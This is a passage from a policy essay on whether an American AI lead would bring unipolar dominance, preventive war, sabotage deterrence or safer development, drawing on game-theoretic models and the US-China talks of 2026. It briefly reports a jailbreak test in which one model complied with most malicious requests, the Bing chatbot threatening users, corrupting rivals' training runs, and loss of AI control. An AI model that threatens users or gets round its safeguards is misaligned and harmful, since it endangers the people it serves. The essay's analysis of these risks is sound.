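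To remove this protection, the United States would need either a first strike that destroyed almost every Chinese nuclear weapon or a nearly perfect defence. A first strike would mean finding and hitting submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and buried stores at almost the same time. Nobody could rehearse such an attack under real conditions, so a president would have to rely on a simulation of thousands of uncertain steps.

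If China had 100 hidden launchers and each American attack had an independent 99% chance of success, the chance of destroying all of them would be only 37%. To have a 99% chance overall, each attack would need to succeed 99.99% of the time. Real failures wouldn't be independent, and a single flaw in the targeting software could ruin many attacks at once.

China could also make the task harder without having equally good AI. It could add decoys, move its weapons at random and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. A cyberattack on those systems might work for a while, but the weapons would still be there afterwards. If American missile defences became very good, China could deliver its weapons in other ways, such as by using underwater drones or smuggling small bombs into American cities. Russia has already developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because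 it feared American missile defences.

Fearon's argument is convincing for a country that has arranged its forces well and has time to adapt. China may not fully meet those conditions yet. According to Brooks and Wohlforth, its 12 nuclear submarines were still noisy enough in 2023 for the US Navy to track them in deep water. Quieter submarines take years to build, and AI might improve American tracking sooner. Fearon accepts that AI could make a first strike less hopeless for a time, and that better cyberattacks could give one side a temporary advantage in conventional war. But a partly successful first strike wouldn't be enough, since a few surviving warheads could kill millions of Americans.

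The best reply to Fearon is that deterrence could fail even if he is right about the technology. Karl Mueller and Miles Brundage, who wrote other chapters in the same volume, warn that a government might attack because it feared that its rival would soon be able to launch a disarming strike, even when no such strike was possible. This is a serious objection to relying on nuclear weapons for peace, but it doesn't show that a lead in AI would make the United States the only great power. A China able to start a nuclear war would still have to be treated as a formidable opponent.

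### An AI leader with a strong rival

If the United States led in AI while China kept its industry and nuclear forces, the result would most likely be an unequal bipolar system. American agencies might read Chinese communications and penetrate Chinese networks much more easily than Chinese agencies could do the same to the United States. American scientists and companies would have better tools, and other countries would have more reason to cooperate with Washington. But the United States couldn't invade China or safely force it to give up anything it considered vital.

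The lead could matter more in a war over Taiwan, since nuclear weapons don't determine who wins a limited battle. Fearon guesses that AI would generally favour defenders, which would help Taiwan, because attackers have to cross open ground, or water in Taiwan's case, where improved sensors and missiles can target them. He also thinks the largest military effect of AI may come from making arms production more efficient, which depends heavily on how well a government and society organise themselves. China makes nearly 30% of the world's manufactured goods, so it could build large numbers of good weapons even if the United States designed better ones.

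Chinese industry also gives Beijing a way to retaliate that better American models wouldn't quickly remove. In 2025 China responded to American tariffs by restricting exports of rare-earth elements, which many advanced products need. Mohan reports that this forced Washington to negotiate, although China couldn't get many US technology restrictions lifted, including those on chips. Although each country could hurt the other, neither could force it to give way completely.

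Mohan would probably still call this world unipolar, and Monteiro might call China a major power within it. A longer lead combined with explosive economic growth could eventually prove them right even by Lind's standard, but the Cold War suggests that this might take a long time. The United States and its allies restricted sales of advanced computers to the Soviet Union, which fell years behind in computing. This contributed to its decline, but for decades it remained a superpower, and American presidents had to treat it as one until its economy and empire failed.

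## Could the move towards one AI power itself cause a war?

A wide American lead in AI could make war less likely, but war could become more likely while the lead is growing. The case for a dominant power mostly concerns the wide lead. In Wohlforth's account, rivals gave up because they couldn't hope to win. A state that is only starting to fall behind may still have hope of winning, and a reason to start a preventive war, which means fighting now because it expects to be weaker later. Anthropic wants to widen the American lead from several months to one or two years, and China would have the most reason to consider a preventive war while that was happening.

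A Chinese attack to stop the United States from pulling ahead looks unlikely at present, mainly because both countries have nuclear weapons. Sabotage is a good deal more likely. The risk of both would rise if China's leaders came to share Amodei's view that a temporary lead might become permanent.

### Why rivals can't simply make a deal

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why sensible governments ever fight, since war destroys things that both sides value. If one state has a 70% chance of winning a disputed territory, both sides should prefer a deal that gives it roughly 70% of the land. Fearon found two main reasons why they might fail to agree. First, governments have private information about their own strength and a motive to bluff about it. Second, they may face a commitment problem: a state can't credibly promise not to exploit greater power once it has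 it, because no authority above states can enforce the promise. Robert Powell showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that a large, rapid shift in power can create this problem and cause war even when both governments know everything about each other.

A simple model shows how. Two states dispute a prize worth 1. War costs each of them c, and the winner keeps the prize for good. The declining state has a chance p of winning now and q of winning later, and it gives weight d to the future and 1 − d to the present. If it fights now, it can expect p − c. If it waits, the most the rising state can offer it today is the whole prize for the time being, which is worth 1 − d. Later it can insist only on what it could get by fighting then, q − c, or on nothing if fighting would cost more than it gained. So it fights now if

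p − c > (1 − d) + d × max(0, q − c)

The table sets d at 0.9 throughout.

| Situation of the declining state | p | q | c | Fighting now | Waiting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expects a large fall | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.10 | War |
| Expects a small fall | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.415 | Peace |
| Expects a large fall, but war is very costly | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.10 | Peace |
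| Is already far behind | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | Peace |
| Is far ahead but about to lose its lead, and war is very costly | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.145 | War |

In the first row, the rising state would gladly offer more to avoid war, which would hurt it too. But the most it can offer is the whole prize today, because it can't commit to concessions in the years when it will be stronger.

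With a cost of 0.1, the declining state fights if it expects its chances to fall from 50% to below about 43%. Once the cost passes 0.40, no fall is large enough to make it fight. Nuclear weapons presumably put the cost above 0.40 for most disputes between the United States and China. But c measures the cost of war relative to what is at stake. A nuclear war over a few islands would destroy far more than the islands are worth, while a government that expected to lose its independence might put c lower. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, call the fear of such a loss "trampling", and think an adversary might accept some risk of nuclear war to avoid it.

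The fourth row supports the theorists who favour dominance, since a state that is already far behind gains nothing by fighting. In the fifth row, however, a leader whose monopoly is about to end has a reason to attack, even if the losses would deter a state evenly matched with its rival.

How long the disadvantage lasts also matters. Suppose each period is a year, and the declining state in the first row gets nothing while it is behind but then returns to even odds. If it is behind for one year, waiting is worth about 0.42, so the state keeps the peace. If it is behind for two years, waiting is worth about 0.39, so the state narrowly prefers to fight. These figures are only illustrative, but they suggest that a lead of the length Anthropic wants need not provoke an attack if Beijing is confident of catching up. Beijing would lose that confidence if it thought Washington would use those two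 years to make the lead permanent.

### Acting on a suspicion

A government rarely knows that a power shift is coming. Suppose the large fall in the first row is only a possibility, and the balance otherwise stays even. With a cost of 0.1, the state still fights if it thinks the fall has more than a one-in-six chance of happening.

Debs and Monteiro illustrated this danger with the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which was meant to stop weapons programmes that turned out not to exist. They also found that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely it is to hit a state that isn't arming. Presumably the threat deters most of the states that would have armed, so a larger share of the remaining suspects are innocent.

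States could easily make such mistakes about AI programmes. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that even tests of a model's abilities are imprecise, and that a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already broken into its networks. Both sides might then expect to win.

In her chapter of a volume written with colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the uncertain period before AGI arrives is more dangerous than AGI itself. She compares it to the early nuclear age, from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She would shorten this period by developing AGI quickly and letting rivals observe the progress through published evaluations and the amount of computing power in use. She assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, which already looks much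 too long, but a shorter wait would help her argument.

Her remedy, openness, deals with only one of Fearon's two causes of war. It can stop a government from attacking over an imagined gap, but not over a real and growing one. In the first row of the table, both states know everything and still fight. Openness does prevent war in Debs and Monteiro's theory, but only by deterring the build-up. For AI, this means openness would have to deter the United States from trying for a decisive lead.

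### Does a race invite attack?

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions used to justify a race to superintelligence are also reasons to avoid one. They accept for argument's sake that the first country with superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care most about survival. China and Russia would then see an American project as a threat to their existence and have a reason to attack it before it succeeded. They might use cyberattacks, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons, and hope that the United States would keep its response limited too.

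Katzke and Futerman think the United States could avoid a serious risk of war under any of three conditions, and they find problems with all of them:

- Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence would mean. But then they wouldn't be racing, and the United States would have no need to race either.
- It might hide its progress. But a project of this size would show in energy use, supply chains and the movements of researchers.
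- China might think it had a good chance of winning the race itself. But that requires a very close race, with no margin left for safety.

Espionage creates a similar bind. If China can steal American models, the lead disappears, and if it can't, it has more reason to attack.

They also quote Amodei's own words as grounds for Chinese alarm. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he wanted a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and imagined an "eternal 1991", a phrase that would remind a reader in Beijing that the Soviet Union ceased to exist that year.

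The argument works well against anyone who accepts its premises, but those premises are extreme. If China kept its ability to retaliate, as Fearon expects it would, superintelligence wouldn't give the United States a decisive advantage, and China would have much less reason to risk a war. The lead would also be worth less to the United States. Supporters of a race can't easily claim both that the winner will dominate the world and that nobody will fight to prevent it.

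Katzke and Futerman are nevertheless optimistic about cooperation. They model the choice between racing and holding back as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do the same. In their example, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should therefore hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is more than one in nine.

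Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, begins with a prisoner's dilemma. The economies of the United States and China would grow fastest if the two cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other, whatever its rival does, so both choose sabotage. The result gets worse when Root adds "wonder weapons", repeated rounds or pre-emptive strikes. It can improve when Root adds dangers that both states share, such as misuse or AI that nobody controls.

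The two models differ mainly in what a state would gain by racing alone. If that payoff were 11 instead of 2 in Katzke and Futerman's example, a state would want to race even against a rival that was sure to hold back, and their trust dilemma would become Root's prisoner's dilemma. Game theory can't determine the payoff, which depends on what superintelligence could do, whether its makers could control it, and how much each government wants to dominate. Amodei's preference for a commanding American lead suggests a payoff closer to Root's.

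### Deterrence by sabotage

In the influential *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose using the threat of attack to keep the peace. They expect rivals to sabotage any state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence, and call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A rival might begin by spying on the project and secretly corrupting its training runs, and could eventually bomb its data centres. They argue that because each state knows this, none will try to pull decisively ahead.

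Hendrycks and colleagues believe that this already describes relations between the leading AI powers. To make it more stable, they want states to explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside them. They still want the United States to compete with China, especially by making its own chips. But the stable world they describe is bipolar, and they think a bid for what Amodei calls a unipolar world would provoke an attack.

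In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr doubts that the threat is credible. Neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. They also wouldn't know when to attack, because AI improves in many small steps and intelligence about the other side's progress is poor. Each side would watch the other with growing paranoia. Mazarr adds that the Cold War analogy is backwards. Mutual assured destruction kept the peace because neither superpower could gain by striking first, while the new scheme relies on both being ready to do so.

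Mazarr's objections apply most strongly to physical attacks. Cyberattacks are cheaper, easier to deny and less likely to start a war. The Stuxnet computer worm, which experts widely attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and Iran did not go to war over it. But the worm only delayed Iran's nuclear programme. If China relied on similar methods, it might slow American developers by a few months, which would matter only if their lead were short.

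Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the argument into three claims and estimates the probability of each:

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70%).
2. If so, China will carry out sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months (about 60%).
3. If it does, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (about 60%).

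Multiplying the three gives about a 25% chance that the scheme works as a brake. The same numbers imply a 42% chance of serious sabotage, and a 17% chance that China carries it out and the United States refuses to back down. That last outcome is the more worrying one, although not every such confrontation would become a war. These figures are one researcher's guesses, but they show that sabotage could fail as a deterrent and still cause a crisis.

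Mazarr would have the two countries formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. Because such promises wouldn't create enough trust by themselves, he would add better intelligence, enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind, and above all resilience. Dispersed and well-protected data centres, for example, give an attacker less to gain. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also puts resilience ahead of winning the race or slowing it down.

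This approach is safer than readiness to bomb data centres, but it depends on Mazarr's expectation that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single moment when one country could dominate. If progress accelerated sharply, well-protected American data centres would stop China from attacking successfully but do little to relieve its fear, because the commitment problem concerns what happens if nobody attacks.

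### How likely is an attack?

Researchers differ widely on how likely such a war is. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end and work by Zachary Burdette at the low end. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) set out the variables that make preventive war more or less likely and applied them to three scenarios. They judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms, and found that a state was more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's.

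That finding fits the last row of the table, and it means some of the danger would come from Washington rather than Beijing. If the United States had AGI and China was about to get it, American leaders might be tempted to stop China while they still could. In the CNAS report, Stokes recommended that the government hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene against Chinese AGI. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that he included military strikes on data centres among the options to consider. Chinese officials can read that recommendation and might see it as a threat, even though planning an exercise is far from planning a war.

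Part of the disagreement over likelihood is about what counts as an attack. Delaney's 42% includes cyberattacks and covert sabotage, while Burdette and Demelash's low estimate is for war, so both could be about right.

The historical record also suggests that nuclear powers are cautious about attacking each other. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and one in Syria in 2007, and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in 2025, but none of the three target countries had the bomb. In the early 1960s American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme and sounded out the Soviet Union about joint action. They decided against it, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. If the United States held back when China had no bomb, it should be much more reluctant to attack now that China has hundreds of warheads.

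Rendall and colleagues give further reasons for doubt. Many leaders still regard superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not destroy a rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine a government risking nuclear war over what looks like ordinary computing. But they note that the United States did risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. They think a government would be more likely to take such a risk if it could see that its rival's AI was rapidly improving itself, and they suggest that the work of coding agents may already show the early stages of this.

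Karl Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, suggests that China might also prefer to let the United States reach AGI first, steal what it could, and try to apply the technology better. Sabotaging American laboratories would then be counterproductive. Russia is less likely to catch up, so Delaney thinks it may have more reason than China to attack. A theory limited to two powers would leave out that danger.

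Since leaders may act on mistaken fears, Mueller advises a leading state not to exaggerate the military power that AGI would bring, although AI companies have an incentive to exaggerate it to investors. Mueller seems to have in mind statements like Amodei's about a commanding and lasting lead. Import AI, a newsletter by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, warns that if experts convince governments that AI will transform world power, they may also convince them that it is worth fighting over. Keeping governments ignorant would be a poor alternative, since they then couldn't prepare for accidents or negotiate limits.

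Leaders already say some of the things that would worry a rival. In September 2026 President Trump said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But Mazarr reports that most accounts of Chinese official thinking describe a gradual competition in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. This view is one of the better reasons to expect peace for now, but a few dramatic breakthroughs could change it quickly.

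### Chips, oil and Taiwan

Export controls carry their own danger because they cut a rival off from something it thinks it needs. Mueller cites Japan in 1941 as a state that started a disastrous war out of strategic desperation. The United States had supplied about 80% of Japan's oil until it froze Japanese assets that July. The Japanese navy had less than two years' supply, so each month of waiting made it weaker. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December, although several of its leaders doubted it could win a long war.

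The parallel is limited. Chinese forces can operate without Nvidia's best chips, but Japan's navy couldn't sail without oil. Japan was already fighting a large war in China, and neither side had nuclear weapons. China has lived with broad American chip controls for four years without going to war over them. The controls would be more dangerous if China's leaders decided that AI was as essential to national survival as oil was to the Japanese navy, and that they were running out of time.

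If that happened, a crisis over Taiwan would be the most likely way for the rivalry to become a war. Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would make such a crisis more likely to escalate, because of the island's chip factories. If the controls stop China from buying Taiwan's best AI chips, China has less reason to want the factories intact, and destroying them would hurt American AI developers more than Chinese ones. New factories in the United States would reduce the temptation to destroy Taiwan's, but they take years to build.

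### The same problem with two AI powers

A bipolar AI world would still have the commitment problem. If the two countries' models were about equally good and AI could speed up its own development, either side might fear that a small gap would suddenly widen. Each would then be in the position of the declining state in the first row, with an even chance of winning now and a poor one later. Copeland argues that a declining power can attack when there are only two great powers of similar strength, and his argument would apply to both countries.

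The risk of seeking a lead has to be compared with the risk of a close race, and both depend on whether AI advances in sudden jumps. If it does, both parity and the transition to a one-power world are fragile. If it advances gradually, both are fairly safe, but a lead is also less valuable. In either case, a country that deliberately tries to pull ahead gives its rival a clearer reason for fear than an accidental gap would.

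Suppose a wide American lead would cut the chance of Chinese domination by ten percentage points. If a war between the two countries would be as bad as that domination, the lead is worth seeking as long as the attempt raises the chance of war by less than ten points. If the war would be five times as bad, because it would probably be nuclear, the limit is two points. Nobody can estimate the chance of such a war that precisely.

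For the danger to outweigh the benefit, China's leaders would probably have to believe that an American lead threatened their independence and would last. They would have to believe this while an attack could still slow the United States down, and expect to keep the fighting limited. Those conditions don't seem to hold in late 2026. Chinese developers are only months behind, China's nuclear forces are growing, and the two presidents agreed in May to set up a channel for talks on AI. But Amodei's case for the lead depends partly on it being decisive and durable, and the more decisive or durable it became, the closer those conditions would be to being met. A lead that gave American developers several extra months but left China able to retaliate and catch up would carry much less risk.

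## Does a wide lead make AI developers more careful?

A wide American lead over China would probably reduce AI accidents somewhat. It would give American developers extra months, but these make AI safer only if developers spend them on testing rather than on the next model. Competition among American companies limits how much the lead would help.

Anthropic argued in May 2026 that a close race leads to rushed releases and makes governments reluctant to regulate for fear of falling behind. It added that talks with China about AI safety go best when the United States has a large advantage. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy adviser, also warns in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that competition leads to corner-cutting. The basic reasoning is sound, because six weeks of tests would use up half of a three-month lead but only a small part of an 18-month one.

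Anthropic adds that Chinese developers are less careful. Only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In a US government test that used a common method of getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These figures are a reason to want American companies to reach dangerous capabilities first, although they measure protection against misuse better than protection against accidents. They don't show that American companies would become more careful with a wider lead.

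### A model of speed and safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

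A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, enmity is 1, and the leader is 0.2 ahead of the second team. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, the second team can win by choosing one just below 0.3, which gives it a nearly 30% chance of success and is better than losing. To be secure, the leader has to cut its own safety level to 0.2. The second team could then catch up only by dropping all precautions, which would make a disaster certain. The leader therefore wins, but at a safety level of 0.2 it has an 80% chance of causing a disaster.

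The leader's safety level is its lead divided by the level of enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity at 1, a lead of 0.6 cuts the risk of disaster to 40%, and a lead of 1 removes it. This result is the clearest theoretical support for Anthropic's position.

But in the same formula, enmity matters as much as the lead. Jeffrey Ding argues in ChinAI that tighter chip controls will undermine cooperation with China on safety. If controls doubled both the lead, from 0.2 to 0.4, and enmity, from 0.5 to 1, the leader's safety level would stay at 0.4.

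### Do more competitors make the race more dangerous?

Ding also doubts that a large American lead necessarily makes AI safer. He quotes Armstrong and colleagues, who found that adding teams sometimes reduces the danger. The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from their formulas with enmity set to 1. Dropping all precautions always gains a team one point, so capability matters more when µ is 10 than when it is 2.

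| What each team knows | µ = 2, two teams | µ = 2, five teams | µ = 10, two teams | µ = 10, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Ding's case is in the middle row, where going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four opponents than against one. Adding teams lowers the risk only when capability matters a great deal and the danger is already low. If the teams know one another's capabilities, adding teams always makes a disaster more likely.

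AI companies are between those two cases, since they can test one another's released models but not the unreleased ones. The quotation is also about the number of teams rather than the size of the lead, so it doesn't weaken Anthropic's argument much.

A better objection is that pushing Chinese developers further behind could make them more reckless. In the model, with two teams, enmity at 1, and each team knowing only its own capability, a team with a capability of 1.6 chooses a safety level of 0.8, while one with a capability of 0.4 chooses 0.2. The weaker team's lower safety level does no harm in the model, because the race ends when the first team wins. In Anthropic's favourable scenario, however, Chinese developers still build comparable AI models a year or two later. An American lead would give everyone else time to prepare for those AI models, but it wouldn't make them safer.

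The table also complicates Kreps's advice to prevent war by letting rivals observe progress. In this model, with full enmity, more information never reduces the danger of an accident and usually increases it. Openness could make governments less likely to attack because of a gap they only imagine, but it could also lead developers to cut corners when they see a real gap. However, Armstrong and colleagues find that when enmity is low and capability matters little, teams that know everyone's capabilities can be safer than teams that know only their own.

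### When is it rational to slow down?

Armstrong and colleagues assume that everyone races. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, examines when two countries would choose not to. Each country develops AGI either at a normal pace or at an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risks. The first to get AGI receives a payoff of A and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both lose c, which stands for dangers such as misuse or loss of control. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates still has a chance x, below one half, of coming first.

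Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of winning from one half to 1 − x, so it gains (0.5 − x) × (A − B). If this gain exceeds c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and both accelerate although both would prefer mutual restraint. If c is larger, it is rational for a country to hold back if it expects its rival to do the same. For example, if A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, the gain from accelerating alone is 2.

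| Choices | Payoffs if c = 1 | Payoffs if c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the normal pace | 6 each | 6 each |
| Only one accelerates | 7 for that country, 3 for the other | 5 for that country, 1 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 5 each | 3 each |

Even when c is 3, a country that expects its rival to accelerate should do the same, because it will suffer the harm anyway and can at least improve its chances. Abraham and colleagues therefore stress the importance of ways to verify restraint. The result depends on their assumption that a second racer adds no danger, which they acknowledge could be wrong. If two racers caused twice as much harm as one, the payoffs in the last column would fall to 0 for each country when both accelerate. A country that expected its rival to accelerate would then do better to hold back and get 1.

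In another version, AGI may arrive in any round, and the countries also earn something from ordinary AI progress until then. Restraint gets harder as AGI seems closer. With the numbers above and c at 1, if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, restraint requires each country to earn about 0.11 more per round at the careful pace than it would by accelerating alone. If the chance is 50%, the difference has to be 1.

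The two countries in this model are equally capable, so it doesn't directly test the effect of a wide lead. To extend it, suppose a leader would win 90% of the time at the normal pace and 95% of the time if it accelerated. With the same prizes, accelerating would gain the leader only 0.4 and lose it 1, so it would do better to be careful, which again supports Anthropic. But if the difference between winning and losing were 100 instead of 8, the same five percentage points would be worth 5, and the leader would accelerate. Amodei's belief that the winner may gain a commanding and lasting advantage is therefore a reason for a leading country to keep rushing, as well as a reason to want a lead.

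### A race inside one country

Anthropic's favourable scenario for 2028 has a small number of labs at the frontier, all in the United States. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader's caution depends on how far it is ahead of the second team, whichever country that team is in. If two American companies were level, a two-year lead over China might not make either of them more careful.

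American companies may feel less enmity towards each other than towards a Chinese rival, in which case the same lead would allow more safety against an American rival than against a Chinese one. Armstrong and colleagues assume equal enmity among all teams, but we can apply their rule to each rival separately. Suppose the leading company is 0.1 ahead of an American rival, with enmity of 0.2 between them, and 0.3 ahead of a Chinese rival, with enmity of 1. The American rival allows the leader a safety level of 0.5, but the Chinese rival allows only 0.3, so the leader chooses 0.3. Widening the gap with China to 0.5 would raise the leader's safety level to 0.5. Widening it further would not raise the safety level any more, because the American rival would then set the limit.

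The release of GPT-4 suggests that both kinds of pressure are real. OpenAI finished training the model in August 2022 and spent about seven months testing and adjusting it before officially releasing it in March 2023. It was well ahead of its competitors and used some of that lead for safety. But its partner Microsoft put a version of GPT-4 into its Bing search engine in February, one day after Google announced a rival chatbot. Within days the Bing chatbot threatened some users, and Microsoft had to limit the length of conversations. Baidu, the first big Chinese company to release a competing chatbot, did so in March. Microsoft was trying to take business from Google, and a wider lead over China would hardly have slowed it down.

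Anthropic's decision to give Mythos Preview only to selected partners at first is a more encouraging case. Limiting the release might have been more expensive for a company with an equally good competitor. Still, one company's restraint with one model is weak evidence, and Anthropic had other reasons to be careful with a model that finds ways to break into computers.

The best argument for a unipolar AI world is that a single government could regulate every frontier company, as in Amodei's example of a US safety law. A lead makes regulation easier, but the government still has to want it. In September 2026, when American models were ahead, President Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Anthropic could reply, perhaps rightly,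 that the lead was too narrow for him to feel secure. But a president may want to preserve a two-year lead just as much as a lead of several months.

### The talks of 2026

Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026. At the time, DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* described the promise of the new channels for dialogue as uncertain. In June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*).

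In September, American officials proposed a system for the US and China to warn each other about AI incidents and kept chip controls out of the talks, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. When Xi visited Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to set up the system and hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. Bessent said in November that he also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

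At their next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, the presidents agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This extends a narrower agreement between Xi and President Joe Biden in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

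All this happened while Chinese models were only months behind, so the two countries evidently don't need a large gap to start talking. Anthropic claimed only that talks go best with a large gap, and the results so far are modest. Neither government has accepted a limit on developing AI or let the other inspect anything. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, it was still unclear from public statements who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

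Growing fear of AI explains the timing of the September agreement better than any change in the lead does. The agreement followed weeks of calls for stricter regulation from prominent people in technology and politics, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). That fits the RAND model, in which restraint becomes possible once both countries believe the danger outweighs the advantage of coming first. An incident channel could strengthen that belief by giving both governments evidence of the same accidents, but it wouldn't verify that either had slowed down.

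In Shenzhen, the leading country resisted stronger rules. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump opposed global regulation that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. One would expect a country that is behind to take Xi's position, since common limits would hold back the leader more. A wider American lead might make Beijing want such limits more, as Anthropic hopes, but it could also make Washington less willing to accept them. The United States and the Soviet Union likewise agreed to limit their nuclear forces only once they were roughly equal.

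Chip controls haven't stopped the talks so far, despite Ding's warning. A new American rule restricting China's access to advanced chips took effect on the day the two presidents met in Shenzhen, and they still planned to meet again in Miami in December. But AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reported that Beijing had vowed to retaliate against such curbs, and quoted a Taiwanese scholar who thought Beijing's aim was "to keep dragging things out and keep talking". If the scholar is right, China's willingness to talk is weak evidence that it would accept limits, with or without a large American lead.

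## Does it matter that the leading state is a democracy?

The leading state's form of government probably matters a lot, but it guarantees less than Amodei's argument requires. A democracy may be a more acceptable leader than an autocracy, but it may still fight many wars against non-democracies, bully its allies, or change its aims after an election. Amodei prefers American leadership because of the two countries' forms of government, which neorealists deliberately leave out of their theory.

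### Power that others can live with

The political scientist John Ikenberry has made the best-known case that American predominance is different. His *Institutions, Strategic Restraint, and the Persistence of American Postwar Order* argues that institutions bind the states that join them, and that neorealists overlooked this when they expected America's alliances to lose influence after the Soviet threat had gone. After a great war, weaker states fear that the winner will either dominate or abandon them. The winner can calm both fears by accepting rules that limit how it uses its power, and in return the others accept its leadership. NATO calmed both fears in Western Europe by tying the United States to the region's defence and giving its governments a regular say in alliance decisions.

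Deudney and Ikenberry, in *The nature and sources of liberal international order*, add that American hegemony is "penetrated", meaning that foreigners have access to Washington's policymaking. An ally's diplomats can read about a plan in the newspapers, lobby Congress against it, and look for an agency that also dislikes it. The allies of an autocracy have fewer people to persuade and much less warning. According to *Crisis of the Old Order*, the opening chapter of a later book by Ikenberry, the United States also offered security and open markets as part of a bargain, and two former enemies, Japan and West Germany, ended up with the second- and third-largest economies in the world.

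If Ikenberry is right, other governments could accept an American lead in AI, provided they had reliable access to the technology and some influence over the rules. The Biden administration's plan to ration chips even to some NATO members was a poor start.

Waltz thought institutions last only while they serve the states that created them. His example is the Bretton Woods system, the postwar arrangement that tied other currencies to the dollar and the dollar to gold. In 1971 President Richard Nixon decided that the system no longer suited the United States and stopped exchanging dollars for gold. Waltz and Ikenberry expect much the same behaviour from a leading state while the rules suit its interests, but they disagree about what it will do when the rules and its interests conflict.

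### Unchecked power in any hands

Waltz's objection to unchecked power applies to democracies too. He noted that America's founders distrusted power without checks and balances at home, and he saw no reason to trust it more abroad. A state with no serious enemy can act when it chooses, so its policy becomes erratic. In Waltz's account, for example, the United States did little about the war in Bosnia until Senator Bob Dole made it an issue in the coming presidential election.

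In *The Remaking of a Unipolar World*, Robert Jervis (2006) observed that the United States behaved more like a revolutionary power after September 2001. This puzzled him because the leading state benefits most from the existing order, so it ought to be the most conservative. He attributed the behaviour partly to personality and the shock of the attacks, but he also thought dominance itself encouraged it. Ikenberry and colleagues summarise three of his reasons: no other state can stop the leader, its interests and fears grow with its power, and people who like the present worry more about losing it.

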